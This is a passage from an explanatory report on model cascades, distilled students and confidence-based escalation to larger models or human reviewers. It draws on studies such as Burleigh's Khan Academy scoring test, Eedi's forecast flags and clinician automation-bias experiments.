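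On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a cascade can beat its larger model. Escalating questions at random gives an average accuracy of 76.4% across all escalation rates, but 75.7% across rates up to 20%. Accuracy under random escalation should rise linearly with the share of questions escalated, so the small model must be roughly 75% accurate and the larger one 77%. The cascade that used only the small model's layers averaged 78.9%, more than the larger model would achieve alone.

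The random forest learns to find questions where escalation would correct an error, but its target doesn't distinguish between questions where escalation changes nothing and those where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the two models are almost equally accurate, as on BoolQ, escalating every question introduces nearly as many errors as it corrects. A target that also counted the introduced errors might work better.

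A method that is only slightly more accurate can still save a lot of computation. Warren and Dras measured how many questions their method had to send to the larger model to match the usual rule's accuracy. The savings account for the computation used by both models.

| Test set | Escalated to match usual rule at 20% | Total cost saved | Escalated to match usual rule at 40% | Total cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
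| BoolQ | 14.1% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 42.5% |
| ARC, easy | 14.4% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 15.9% |
| ARC, challenge | 8.6% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 14.9% |
| MMLU | 12.5% | 19.5% | 29.6% | 17.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.8% | 5.8% | 34.1% | 10.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 42.5% is the saving in total cost on BoolQ, although the introduction describes it as a reduction in escalated questions. Escalated questions fell by 62%, but total cost fell by less because the small model still has to answer every question. This saving was unusually large because the usual rule gained almost nothing by escalating 40% of questions instead of 20%, so the new method needed only one more percentage point of escalation to keep up. Savings in the other nine comparisons were between 6% and 29%.

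Training the random forest requires correct labels and answers from both models. The tests cover only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer pair of models would need its own proxy and random forest because both depend on which questions the larger model gets right.

### When the teacher reviews its own student

In a distilled cascade, the teacher is the obvious choice for the larger model because it is already available and usually more accurate than the student. But the student learned from the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so some of its errors will be copies of the teacher's. If the student flags one of these errors, the teacher will probably give the same wrong answer, and the system will treat that answer as checked.

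In the earlier example, the student flagged 200 of its 1,000 answers, and 90 of those were wrong. It left another 60 errors unflagged. A reviewer that repeats 60% of the flagged errors and corrects the rest leaves 54 of them, or 114 errors including the unflagged ones. A reviewer that repeats 30% leaves 27, or 87 in total. If each reviewer also makes 11 of the correct flagged answers wrong, escalation removes a net 25 errors with the first reviewer and 52 with the second, although the student's flags are the same in both cases.

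A teacher can't repeat more of the student's errors than it makes in total, so one that is wrong on 40 of the 1,000 questions can't repeat 54 errors. Within that limit, its accuracy is little help in estimating how many it repeats. In the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher made 67 errors and the student made 74. Those totals are consistent with all of the teacher's errors being among the student's, or none of them.

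A student that has learned its teacher's confidence from soft targets will probably not flag wrong answers that the teacher gives with high confidence. It is more likely to flag questions on which the teacher also had low confidence, or which were too difficult only for the student. The teacher has a good chance of correcting errors caused by the student's smaller capacity.

Applying Gatekeeper after distillation could change which errors the student hands to the teacher. If the training labels have been independently checked, an error the student inherited from the teacher counts as wrong, and training lowers the student's confidence in it. More inherited errors would then reach the teacher, which would tend to repeat them. The result is worse if the developer has no such labels and uses the teacher's answers instead, because inherited errors then count as right and Gatekeeper makes the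 student more confident in them.

Whether Gatekeeper's loss of accuracy is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer. Suppose fine-tuning increases the student's errors from 150 to 180 but raises the number of errors among its 200 flags from 90 to 140, so that unflagged errors fall from 60 to 40. If the reviewer repeats 30% of the flagged errors, the total left after review falls from 87 to 82. If it repeats 60%, the total rises from 114 to 124. These figures assume a constant repeat rate, but the rate would probably fall somewhat after fine-tuning, because a larger model should find many of the questions the student used to get right easy.

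Measurements of shared errors show that the choice of reviewer could matter a great deal, but none gives a rate for a student and its teacher. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, but different companies made the two models, so the rate is weak evidence about a student that has learned from its reviewer. Llama would not necessarily correct the other 90.4%, since it could give a different wrong answer or vary between attempts. The five copies of Basenji2, by contrast, often agreed on wrong predictions, but they were not teacher and student either. The two Llama 2 models in the bi-directional cascade are closer to such a pair in size and origin, but neither was distilled from the other, and Warren and Dras don't report how often both gave the same wrong answer.

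A developer can measure the rate by running both models on a few hundred labelled questions and counting how many of the student's flagged errors the teacher repeats. Running a model from another family on the same flagged questions would show whether it is a better reviewer. A model with lower overall accuracy than the teacher could still be the better reviewer if it is right more often on the questions the student flags. If the system passes disagreements on to a person, a different wrong answer from the reviewer is also less harmful than a repeated one, because the disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong.

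## Khan Academy's test of confidence-based escalation

The cascades in the previous section need extra training or access to a model's internal probabilities. Developers who rent models from commercial providers often can't do the training or see the probabilities, but they can prompt any model for a confidence score. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested whether that score is enough to decide which answers to escalate. Burleigh works at Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and tests online, and the models' task was to mark pupils' explanations of their maths.

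### The scoring task

In some items on Khan Academy's high-school maths tests, the pupil solves a problem and then discusses their reasoning with a chatbot for up to four turns. A scoring system uses the conversation to determine whether the pupil has met each criterion in the marking guide.

Burleigh used 1,200 recorded conversations on four items, two in algebra and two in geometry. The items have seven criteria in total, which makes 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three expert raters judged each decision independently, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The raters were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on the other 213.

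Only a quarter of the correct verdicts were "met", so a scorer that always answered "not met" would be 75% accurate without reading anything. Burleigh therefore measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the scorer and the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "met". For the scorer that always answers "not met", both are 0.75 and kappa is 0. A scorer that answers "met" a quarter of the time would agree with the experts by chance on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of decisions. If its accuracy is 91.7%, its kappa is 0.292/0.375, or 0.78. Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.027 to kappa on this task.

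### Asking for confidence

The test used a small and a large model from each of three companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. None was trained for the task. The small model received the problem, the conversation and one criterion, and wrote up to 25 words of reasoning followed by its verdict. After giving its verdict, it answered the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" with a number from 0 to 100.

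Burleigh relied on stated confidence for practical reasons. Anthropic does not give customers token probabilities, OpenAI withholds them for reasoning models, and sampling ten answers per decision would use up the money a cascade is meant to save.

| Small model | AUROC | Distinct values | ECE | Mean confidence, unanimous | Mean confidence, split | Correlation with raters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
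| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.042 | 0.909 | 0.833 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 36 | 0.073 | 0.824 | 0.769 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 0.097 | 0.994 | 0.980 | −0.18 |

Haiku's AUROC is higher than any earlier result for stated confidence that Burleigh knew of, though the earlier tests used other tasks. Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, and its stated confidence was almost always close to certainty. So models can differ greatly in how useful their stated confidence is, even before training with a method such as CaOPD to improve it.

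### Confidence and disagreement among experts

The last three columns compare the models' confidence with how much the raters disagreed and how long they took to decide, two signs that a decision was hard for people. Some raters left a conversation open for hours, so Burleigh capped each rater's longest times, put all the raters' times on a common scale and took the median across the three raters. Stated confidence was lower for all three models where the raters disagreed or took longer, and the relationship was strongest for Haiku.

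This doesn't prove that the models recognise ambiguity. Burleigh points out that a long conversation could slow down a rater and lower a model's confidence even if the pupil's explanation is clear.

Within the split decisions, confidence was a poor guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 for Haiku, 0.60 for nano and 0.51 for Flash-Lite. But what counts as an error on these decisions is also doubtful. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that contradicts the majority agrees with the third expert. This may apply to nearly half of Haiku's roughly 174 errors. Its mean confidence on split decisions was 0.833 and its ECE was 0.209, so if it was overconfident throughout, it matched the majority about 62% of the time and missed it on about 80 of the 213 decisions.

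### Choosing a threshold

Every model had already scored all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could simulate a cascade at any threshold without running the models again. At each threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, he replaced the small model's verdict with the large model's wherever the small model's confidence was below the threshold, then computed kappa and cost. He discarded a threshold if another was both cheaper and more accurate. From the rest, he chose the cheapest one that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. If none did, he chose the one with the highest kappa.

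The table shows the results. The cascades' costs follow from the cost of each model and the number of escalated decisions.

| System | Threshold | Escalated | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Median time (s) | 95th percentile of time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | – | – | 0.783 | $1.64 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Claude cascade | 0.77 | 7% | 0.802 | $2.27 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Opus alone | – | – | 0.819 | $9.49 | 5.3 | 14.8 |
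| GPT-5.4 nano alone | – | – | 0.677 | $0.30 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT cascade | 0.80 | 47% | 0.763 | $3.54 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | – | – | 0.770 | $6.88 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Flash-Lite alone | – | – | 0.740 | $0.39 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini cascade | 0.99 | 13% | 0.783 | $1.09 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | – | – | 0.810 | $5.59 | 9.1 | 36.2 |

Burleigh's main result is that the Claude cascade came close to Opus at 76% lower cost and 61% lower latency. The GPT cascade cut cost by 49% and latency by 64%, and the Gemini cascade cut them by 81% and 82%.

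The latency figures are medians. When a cascade escalates only 7% of decisions, its median latency is almost the same as the small model's, and only the few pupils whose answers go to both models wait longer. At the 95th percentile, the Claude cascade was still 44% faster than Opus, but the GPT cascade was only 6% faster than GPT-5.4.

Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure the result can make the result look too good. Burleigh checked this with five-fold cross-validation, choosing the threshold on 80% of the decisions and testing it on the other 20%, five times. The average kappas were 0.804, 0.764 and 0.784 for the Claude, GPT and Gemini cascades, practically the same as in the table, and the chosen thresholds hardly changed. This is good evidence that the thresholds weren't fitted to chance features of the data. It is weaker evidence that they would work on a new maths problem,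 because all five parts came from the same four items. Leaving out one item at a time would have been a harder test.

### How much did escalation add?

Most of the saving in the Claude cascade comes from using Haiku, which alone would have cut the cost by 83%. Escalation raised kappa from 0.783 to 0.802, or about 15 more correct verdicts in 2,100, and cost 38% more than Haiku alone.

The cascade achieved about half of the improvement that using Opus for every decision would have brought, for only 8% of the extra cost. Sending the same number of decisions to Opus at random would have raised kappa by only about 0.002. Haiku's confidence was therefore useful for choosing which decisions to check, but the possible gain was small because Haiku was already nearly as good as Opus.

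It is less certain that the gain is real. Burleigh tested the cascade against Opus and found a difference of −0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to +0.005. He concludes that there is no detectable loss, but the interval also includes −0.036, the difference between Haiku alone and Opus. He did not test the cascade against Haiku alone. A net gain of 15 verdicts would be statistically significant only if Haiku and Opus disagreed on fewer than about 60 of the 139 escalated decisions, and Burleigh doesn't report how many they disagreed on.

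### Was confidence the bottleneck?

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the small model's confidence determines whether a cascade works, and he presents Gemini as the failure. Its cascade was the only one that did statistically detectably worse than its large model, and he writes that it could not identify which cases to escalate. But his figures suggest that it identified them about as well as Haiku did. Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.25 on the decisions it escalated and 0.83 on those it kept, compared with Haiku's 0.21 and 0.83. These kappas imply that a little over a third of the verdicts each small model escalated were wrong. Escalation closed about 60% of the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini cascade matched Haiku alone at two-thirds of the cost, and was cheaper and more accurate than the GPT cascade.

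Flash-Lite's three confidence values do prevent adjustment. Given the overall mean of 0.99, nearly all the decisions that the cascade kept must have had a confidence of 100. More than half of Flash-Lite's errors were probably among these decisions, and no threshold can separate them from the correct verdicts. A school that wanted to pay for more checking would have to escalate nearly everything.

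Burleigh attributes the GPT cascade's high escalation rate to underconfidence, since nano's average confidence was about six points below its accuracy. But uniform underconfidence can't explain the rate, because his procedure, as he notes, depends only on how the confidence values rank. Nano's weaker ranking and the 0.02 rule are a better explanation. Nano started 0.093 below GPT-5.4, so escalation had to close 78% of the gap to come within 0.02. Haiku started only 0.036 below Opus and had to close 44%. Comparing the three cascades at the same escalation rate would have separated the effect of confidence quality from the effect of gap size.

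### Choosing the reviewer

Haiku alone also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, with a kappa of 0.783 against 0.770, at about a quarter of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that Haiku scores better, but it gives no reason to prefer the larger model as a reviewer. If nano had passed its 990 flagged decisions to Haiku, the cascade would have cost about $1.07 per 1,000 decisions instead of $3.54. Burleigh simulated only pairs of models from the same company, although he had collected the verdicts needed to try every combination.

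The comparison between small and large models also mixes size with reasoning effort, because the large models ran with extended reasoning set to "high" and the small ones ran without it. This setting accounts for part of the price difference. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, lists GPT-5.4 at about 12 times nano's price per token, but in Burleigh's test it cost 23 times as much per decision, presumably because it wrote more tokens. The test did not check whether Haiku with extended reasoning would be a cheaper reviewer than Opus, or whether Opus without it would be nearly as accurate.

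Some flagged decisions may be impossible for any reviewer to settle. Haiku was less confident on split decisions, so split decisions probably make up much more than 10% of what it escalated, though Burleigh doesn't count them. Opus reached a kappa of only 0.47 on the escalated decisions. When the conversation is too short or vague to show what the pupil understood, a second model judges the same inadequate evidence. In a live test, the chatbot could ask the pupil one more question instead.

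Tests with less carefully prepared questions would probably produce more of these ambiguous cases. Burleigh used only criteria on which the raters agreed well, with a kappa of at least 0.70 for each. Khan Academy's *Exploring How to Improve Assessment with AI* describes a tool for revising items until their scoring is reliable. Of 17 items, 59% passed before revision and all passed afterwards.

### Which of these models are students?

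Burleigh does not discuss distillation, and the developers reveal little about whether they used it for these three small models.

Google comes closest to confirming it. On the Latent Space podcast *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean called distillation "a key technique for making the smaller models more capable" and said Google can distil its Pro models into its Flash models. Google's earlier paper *Gemma 2* (2024) mentions that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. But the model card for the model in the test, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), describes it only as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and does not mention distillation.

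According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions". The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, as well as data that the company generated internally. That data could include a larger model's answers, but the card doesn't include that detail.

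OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* calls nano the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5.4 and recommends it for classification, but doesn't explain how OpenAI made it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the previous generation's nano model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which neither implies nor rules out distillation. A table in *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists both GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as distilled, but it comes from outside researchers and is not confirmation from the developers.

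At least one of the three is therefore likely to be a student, but nobody outside the companies can tell which teacher it had, whether it learned from soft targets or written answers, or whether its training covered stated confidence. Flash-Lite's near-constant certainty resembles what Zhang and colleagues found after self-distillation, but the models they tested were already overconfident before that training. Testing whether distillation caused the difference between Haiku and Flash-Lite would require versions of the same small model trained with and without it.

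The missing information also matters for choosing a reviewer, because if Haiku learned from an earlier Opus model, Opus 4.6 may repeat more of Haiku's errors than an unrelated model would. There are only two possible verdicts, so a reviewer that fails to correct an error repeats it. Even if Anthropic never discloses how it trained Haiku, Burleigh's data would show how often Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each repeat the errors that Haiku flagged.

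## Flagged answers sent to a person

Eedi, an online platform for school maths, proposes to pass doubtful forecasts to a teacher, rather than to a larger model as Burleigh's cascades do with doubtful verdicts. Its models use a pupil's earlier answers to estimate the chance that the pupil will get the next question right, which can help the platform decide what to ask. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Defer*, added a flag to three models of this kind without retraining them. None of the three is a distilled student, but the same flag would work on one.

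### Eedi's uncertain forecasts

The flag uses Monte Carlo dropout, as CaRE-KD does. Mitton and colleagues run each model 100 times per forecast, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and flag the forecasts with the highest variance. The models have only 1.2 to 3.3 million parameters, so 100 runs are practical. For a larger model, a student could learn to predict the spread in one run, as DEGU does for ensembles.

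The test used about 149,000 answers from 1,493 pupils who were not in the training data. The three models forecast 72.2% to 72.4% of these answers correctly. When 20% of the forecasts were flagged, accuracy on the rest was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher, and the flagged forecasts were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others. The paper gives figures only for this 20% share, but its plots show accuracy on the unflagged forecasts rising steadily as more are flagged.

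These ratios imply that about 37% to 40% of the flagged forecasts were wrong, compared with 25% of the rest. In 1,000 forecasts with 277 errors, the 200 flagged forecasts would include 74 to 79 errors, while 200 random picks would include about 55. The flag is therefore useful but misses most of the errors, partly because pupils are hard to predict. A calibrated model that picks the likelier of two outcomes is wrong at most half the time, so even the best choice of 200 of its forecasts would contain only about 100 errors.

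Mitton and colleagues also tried flagging with item response theory, a standard statistical model that estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. Dropout variance improved the separation between questions that pupils got right and wrong about five times as much as item response theory did. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because the statistical model estimated ability from 30 answers, while the networks could use up to 99. They postponed comparing dropout variance with the networks' ordinary confidence, which was the better guide to errors in Malinin and colleagues' image experiments.

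The models flagged the fewest forecasts about the weakest quarter of pupils, 16% to 17%. This avoids sending every struggling pupil to a schoolteacher, but it isn't necessarily good for those pupils. The models often forecast failure on hard questions with high confidence, and a mistaken forecast of this kind would usually go unflagged. They flagged 22% to 29% of forecasts about pupils in Years 9 to 11, compared with 15% to 18% in Years 5 to 8, probably because the older pupils' questions are harder.

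Mitton and colleagues removed the flagged forecasts and measured accuracy on the rest. They did not include a schoolteacher in the study or simulate one, so it is unknown whether a schoolteacher would forecast a pupil's next answer better than the model. They also suggest giving the pupil an easier diagnostic question or a short quiz instead, which would provide new evidence about what the pupil understands.

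### When a check is worth its cost

Eedi's 20% is a choice about how many forecasts to flag and does not take account of what a check costs. A cost rule flags an answer only if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review:

p · r · C > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, C is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a review. If the reviewer corrects 80% of errors, an error costs $50 and a review costs $2, the threshold is

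p > 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.05

so the rule flags every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace this approach to work by Chow in 1970, in which declining to answer has a fixed cost. They warn that this cost is hard to define and depends heavily on the context.

The rule depends on calibrated confidence. Suppose a student assigns a confidence of 0.96 to each of 1,000 answers, but only 850 are right. With p = 0.04, a check appears to save $1.60, less than its $2 cost, so the rule flags none of the answers. The true p is 0.15, so each check would save $6 on average. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $2,000 and prevent $6,000 worth of errors, so overconfidence costs the developer $4,000. This can happen even when the student discriminates well. It may assign 0.99 to other answers that are right 98% of the time, which ranks the two groups correctly, but the rule flags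 neither group because both confidences are above the 0.95 threshold.

Miscalibration matters here only if it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. If a student assigns 0.60 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, the rule still correctly flags them, because both values are below the threshold. If held-out answers with 0.96 confidence are right 85% of the time, the developer can raise the threshold above 0.96.

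The rule also assumes that reviewers never make a right answer wrong. If they do so with a share w of the right answers they see, and these new errors also cost $50, the condition becomes

p · r · C − (1 − p) · w · C > c

With w = 0.1, the threshold rises from 5% to about 16%. Checking the 1,000 answers in the example is then no longer worthwhile, because the average saving per check falls from $6 to $1.75. A developer using the cost rule therefore has to measure the reviewers as well as the student.

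### A fixed number of checks

Many organisations can't pay for another check every time the rule calls for one. If reviewers have time for 200 answers in every 1,000, and all errors are equally serious and equally easy to correct, they should check the 200 answers most likely to be wrong. This requires discrimination but not calibration, because halving every stated chance of error would leave the same 200 answers ranked highest.

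*Knowing What You Know* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which 20% of business transactions to send to people. Choosing by the model's raw confidence left 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed, while choosing by a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer left 29.1%. With the second method, 92.5% of the reviewed transactions needed correcting, which implies that about 26% of all transactions did. Because people reviewed only 20%, even a perfect ranking would have left about 23% of the corrections unreviewed, so the second method achieved more than half of the possible improvement over raw confidence.

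With a fixed review quota, recalibrating a score without changing its order can't change which transactions people review, so this improvement must come from better discrimination rather than from calibration, which the paper credits.

A review quota stays the same when the number of errors changes. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers in each batch of 1,000. If a batch contains 20 errors, at least 180 of the checked answers are correct. If a distribution shift raises the number of errors to 400, at least 200 errors go out unreviewed. A fixed confidence threshold would flag more answers after such a shift, provided that the student became less confident, but reviewers would then need time to check the extra answers.

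Developers can also set targets for both accuracy and the share of answers flagged. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for medical-image classifiers, aiming to flag 5% of images and reach 99% accuracy on the rest. The two targets can conflict. On a small set of head scans, their method flagged 6.7% of the images but reached only 92.9% accuracy on the rest. As in Eedi's test, the researchers counted the flagged cases as deferred without asking anyone to decide them.

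### Learning when a person will do better

The cost rule uses one value of r for every answer, although a reviewer may be good at some kinds of cases and poor at others. Learning to defer accounts for this by estimating from a sample of the person's past decisions whether the person or the model is more likely to be right. A doctor might do better on a case because they have a test result that the model lacks. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the human expert in this approach as already trained, impossible to change and possibly inconsistent.

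CoDoC, an early medical example that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns when to rely on an AI model's reading of an image and when to defer to clinicians. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure without missing more cancers. But Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical and used existing records. The clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that a model might pass them a case, and people may decide differently when they know.

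### How people respond to a deferred image

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether they do. They asked 198 people recruited online to say whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images that the model had deferred, half of which it had classified wrongly. The images came with no message, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's answer, or both the statement and the answer. Everyone saw 20 images in each of these four conditions. The table gives the share of images people classified correctly. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

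| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing them the model's answer did harm. Accuracy fell from 50.6% with no message to 41.9% on images the model had got wrong, but rose by 5.1 percentage points on images it had got right.

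Whether showing the answer helps therefore depends on how often the model is right about the cases it flags. Given a loss of 8.7 points when the model is wrong and a gain of 5.1 when it is right, showing the answer helps only when the model is right on more than about 63% of flagged cases. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred, so hiding its answer would still have been slightly better. The 63% threshold comes from one task and one group of people, but the same problem is likely elsewhere because a good flag selects answers that are often wrong.

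These reviewers also corrected far fewer errors than the 80% in the cost example. Without seeing the model's answer, they were right on only about half of the images it had got wrong, no better than guessing, and on 66% of those it had got right. The images that the model got wrong tended to be harder for people too, so human reviewers can share a model's errors much as a larger model can. At these rates, the reviewers would be about 60% accurate on the full set, only two points above the model. Most of them had no special knowledge of wildlife, but the two experts who took the same test also did better when they knew that the model had deferred.

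### Missed treatments after a deferral

A deferral message can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients who had trouble breathing and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

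Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In those six, 125 of the clinicians saw the model's predictions for all three conditions. For the other 134, the system replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld predictions. The table covers only the decisions for which the deferral system would withhold the prediction.

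| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Needless treatments (false positive rate) | Missed treatments (false negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Model's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions swayed the clinicians. Withholding them brought needless treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about 11 percentage points higher, a significant increase. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

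The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the change. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group had only 78 people and also differed in age, sex and training.

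This test favours flagging in one respect, since a real student would flag only some of its wrong answers and more of its right ones. It also shows a problem with weighting all errors equally. If a missed treatment does more harm than a needless one, a deferral message can make patients worse off even when total accuracy barely changes.

### When most flags are alike

Flags can also affect people's decisions by changing the mix of cases they review. A model trained on few examples of a class tends to be unsure about that class, so it flags a large share of those cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found this with three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rare class.

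In an experiment on how a lopsided set of flags affects people, 226 participants sorted 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Nobody received feedback. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced set, but only 62% when most of the galaxies were smooth. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority.

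Average accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with the uneven ones. In the main analysis, this overall difference was not statistically significant, but participants did significantly worse on the more common class. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. After such a run, participants in the two uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to tell reviewers that most of their flagged cases may have the same correct answer.

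A reviewer's accuracy, r, can change when the developer changes the student or the threshold. If r was 80% on a balanced sample of cases, it may be lower on the cases flagged after the change, so the developer should measure it again on those cases.

### Answers without a flag

Flags might also make people less careful with unflagged answers. Human-factors researchers call it an omission error when someone misses a problem that an automated aid did not point out (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Earlier research summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that people pay less attention to tasks that a machine is handling. If a student model flags 20% of its answers, people may assume that someone has checked the other 80%.

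None of the three experiments above measures whether flags make people trust the unflagged answers more. Bondi and colleagues showed people only deferred images, as did Pesenti and colleagues, and Jabbour and colleagues report results only for the decisions with potentially harmful predictions. There is evidence that people follow wrong advice when it comes without a warning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the two figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. That study had no flags, so it can't show whether they affect trust in the remaining answers.

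One could test this by planting known errors among the unflagged answers and comparing how many of them readers notice with and without flags on the other answers. The effect would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit of flagging. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 60 errors go unflagged and reviewers correct 72 flagged ones. If readers used to notice a third of the 60 and now notice none, 20 more errors get through, still far fewer than the 72 corrected. The loss would be larger relative to the benefit for a flag like Eedi's, which misses most of the errors.

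To reduce over-reliance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs. It notes that the size of the problem varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. *Trusting the Tool* mentions studies in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. This fits the wildlife result, where people did best when they knew the model had deferred but did not see its answer.

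### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. The design must also help these people stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much. The article does not require systems to flag uncertain answers, but a reliable flag would help people decide when to overrule the system.

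The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as evaluating what pupils have learned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

The experiments suggest that being able to override a model is not enough by itself. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could ignore the model, but its wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

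No published study appears to have combined a distilled student, the student's own flags and human reviewers. Eedi has flags but no reviewers, and its models are not distilled. Bondi and colleagues had real flags and reviewers, but their model was an ensemble. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A study that combined all three elements would need a control group that reviews the same number of randomly chosen answers, since reviewers correct some errors even without a useful flag.
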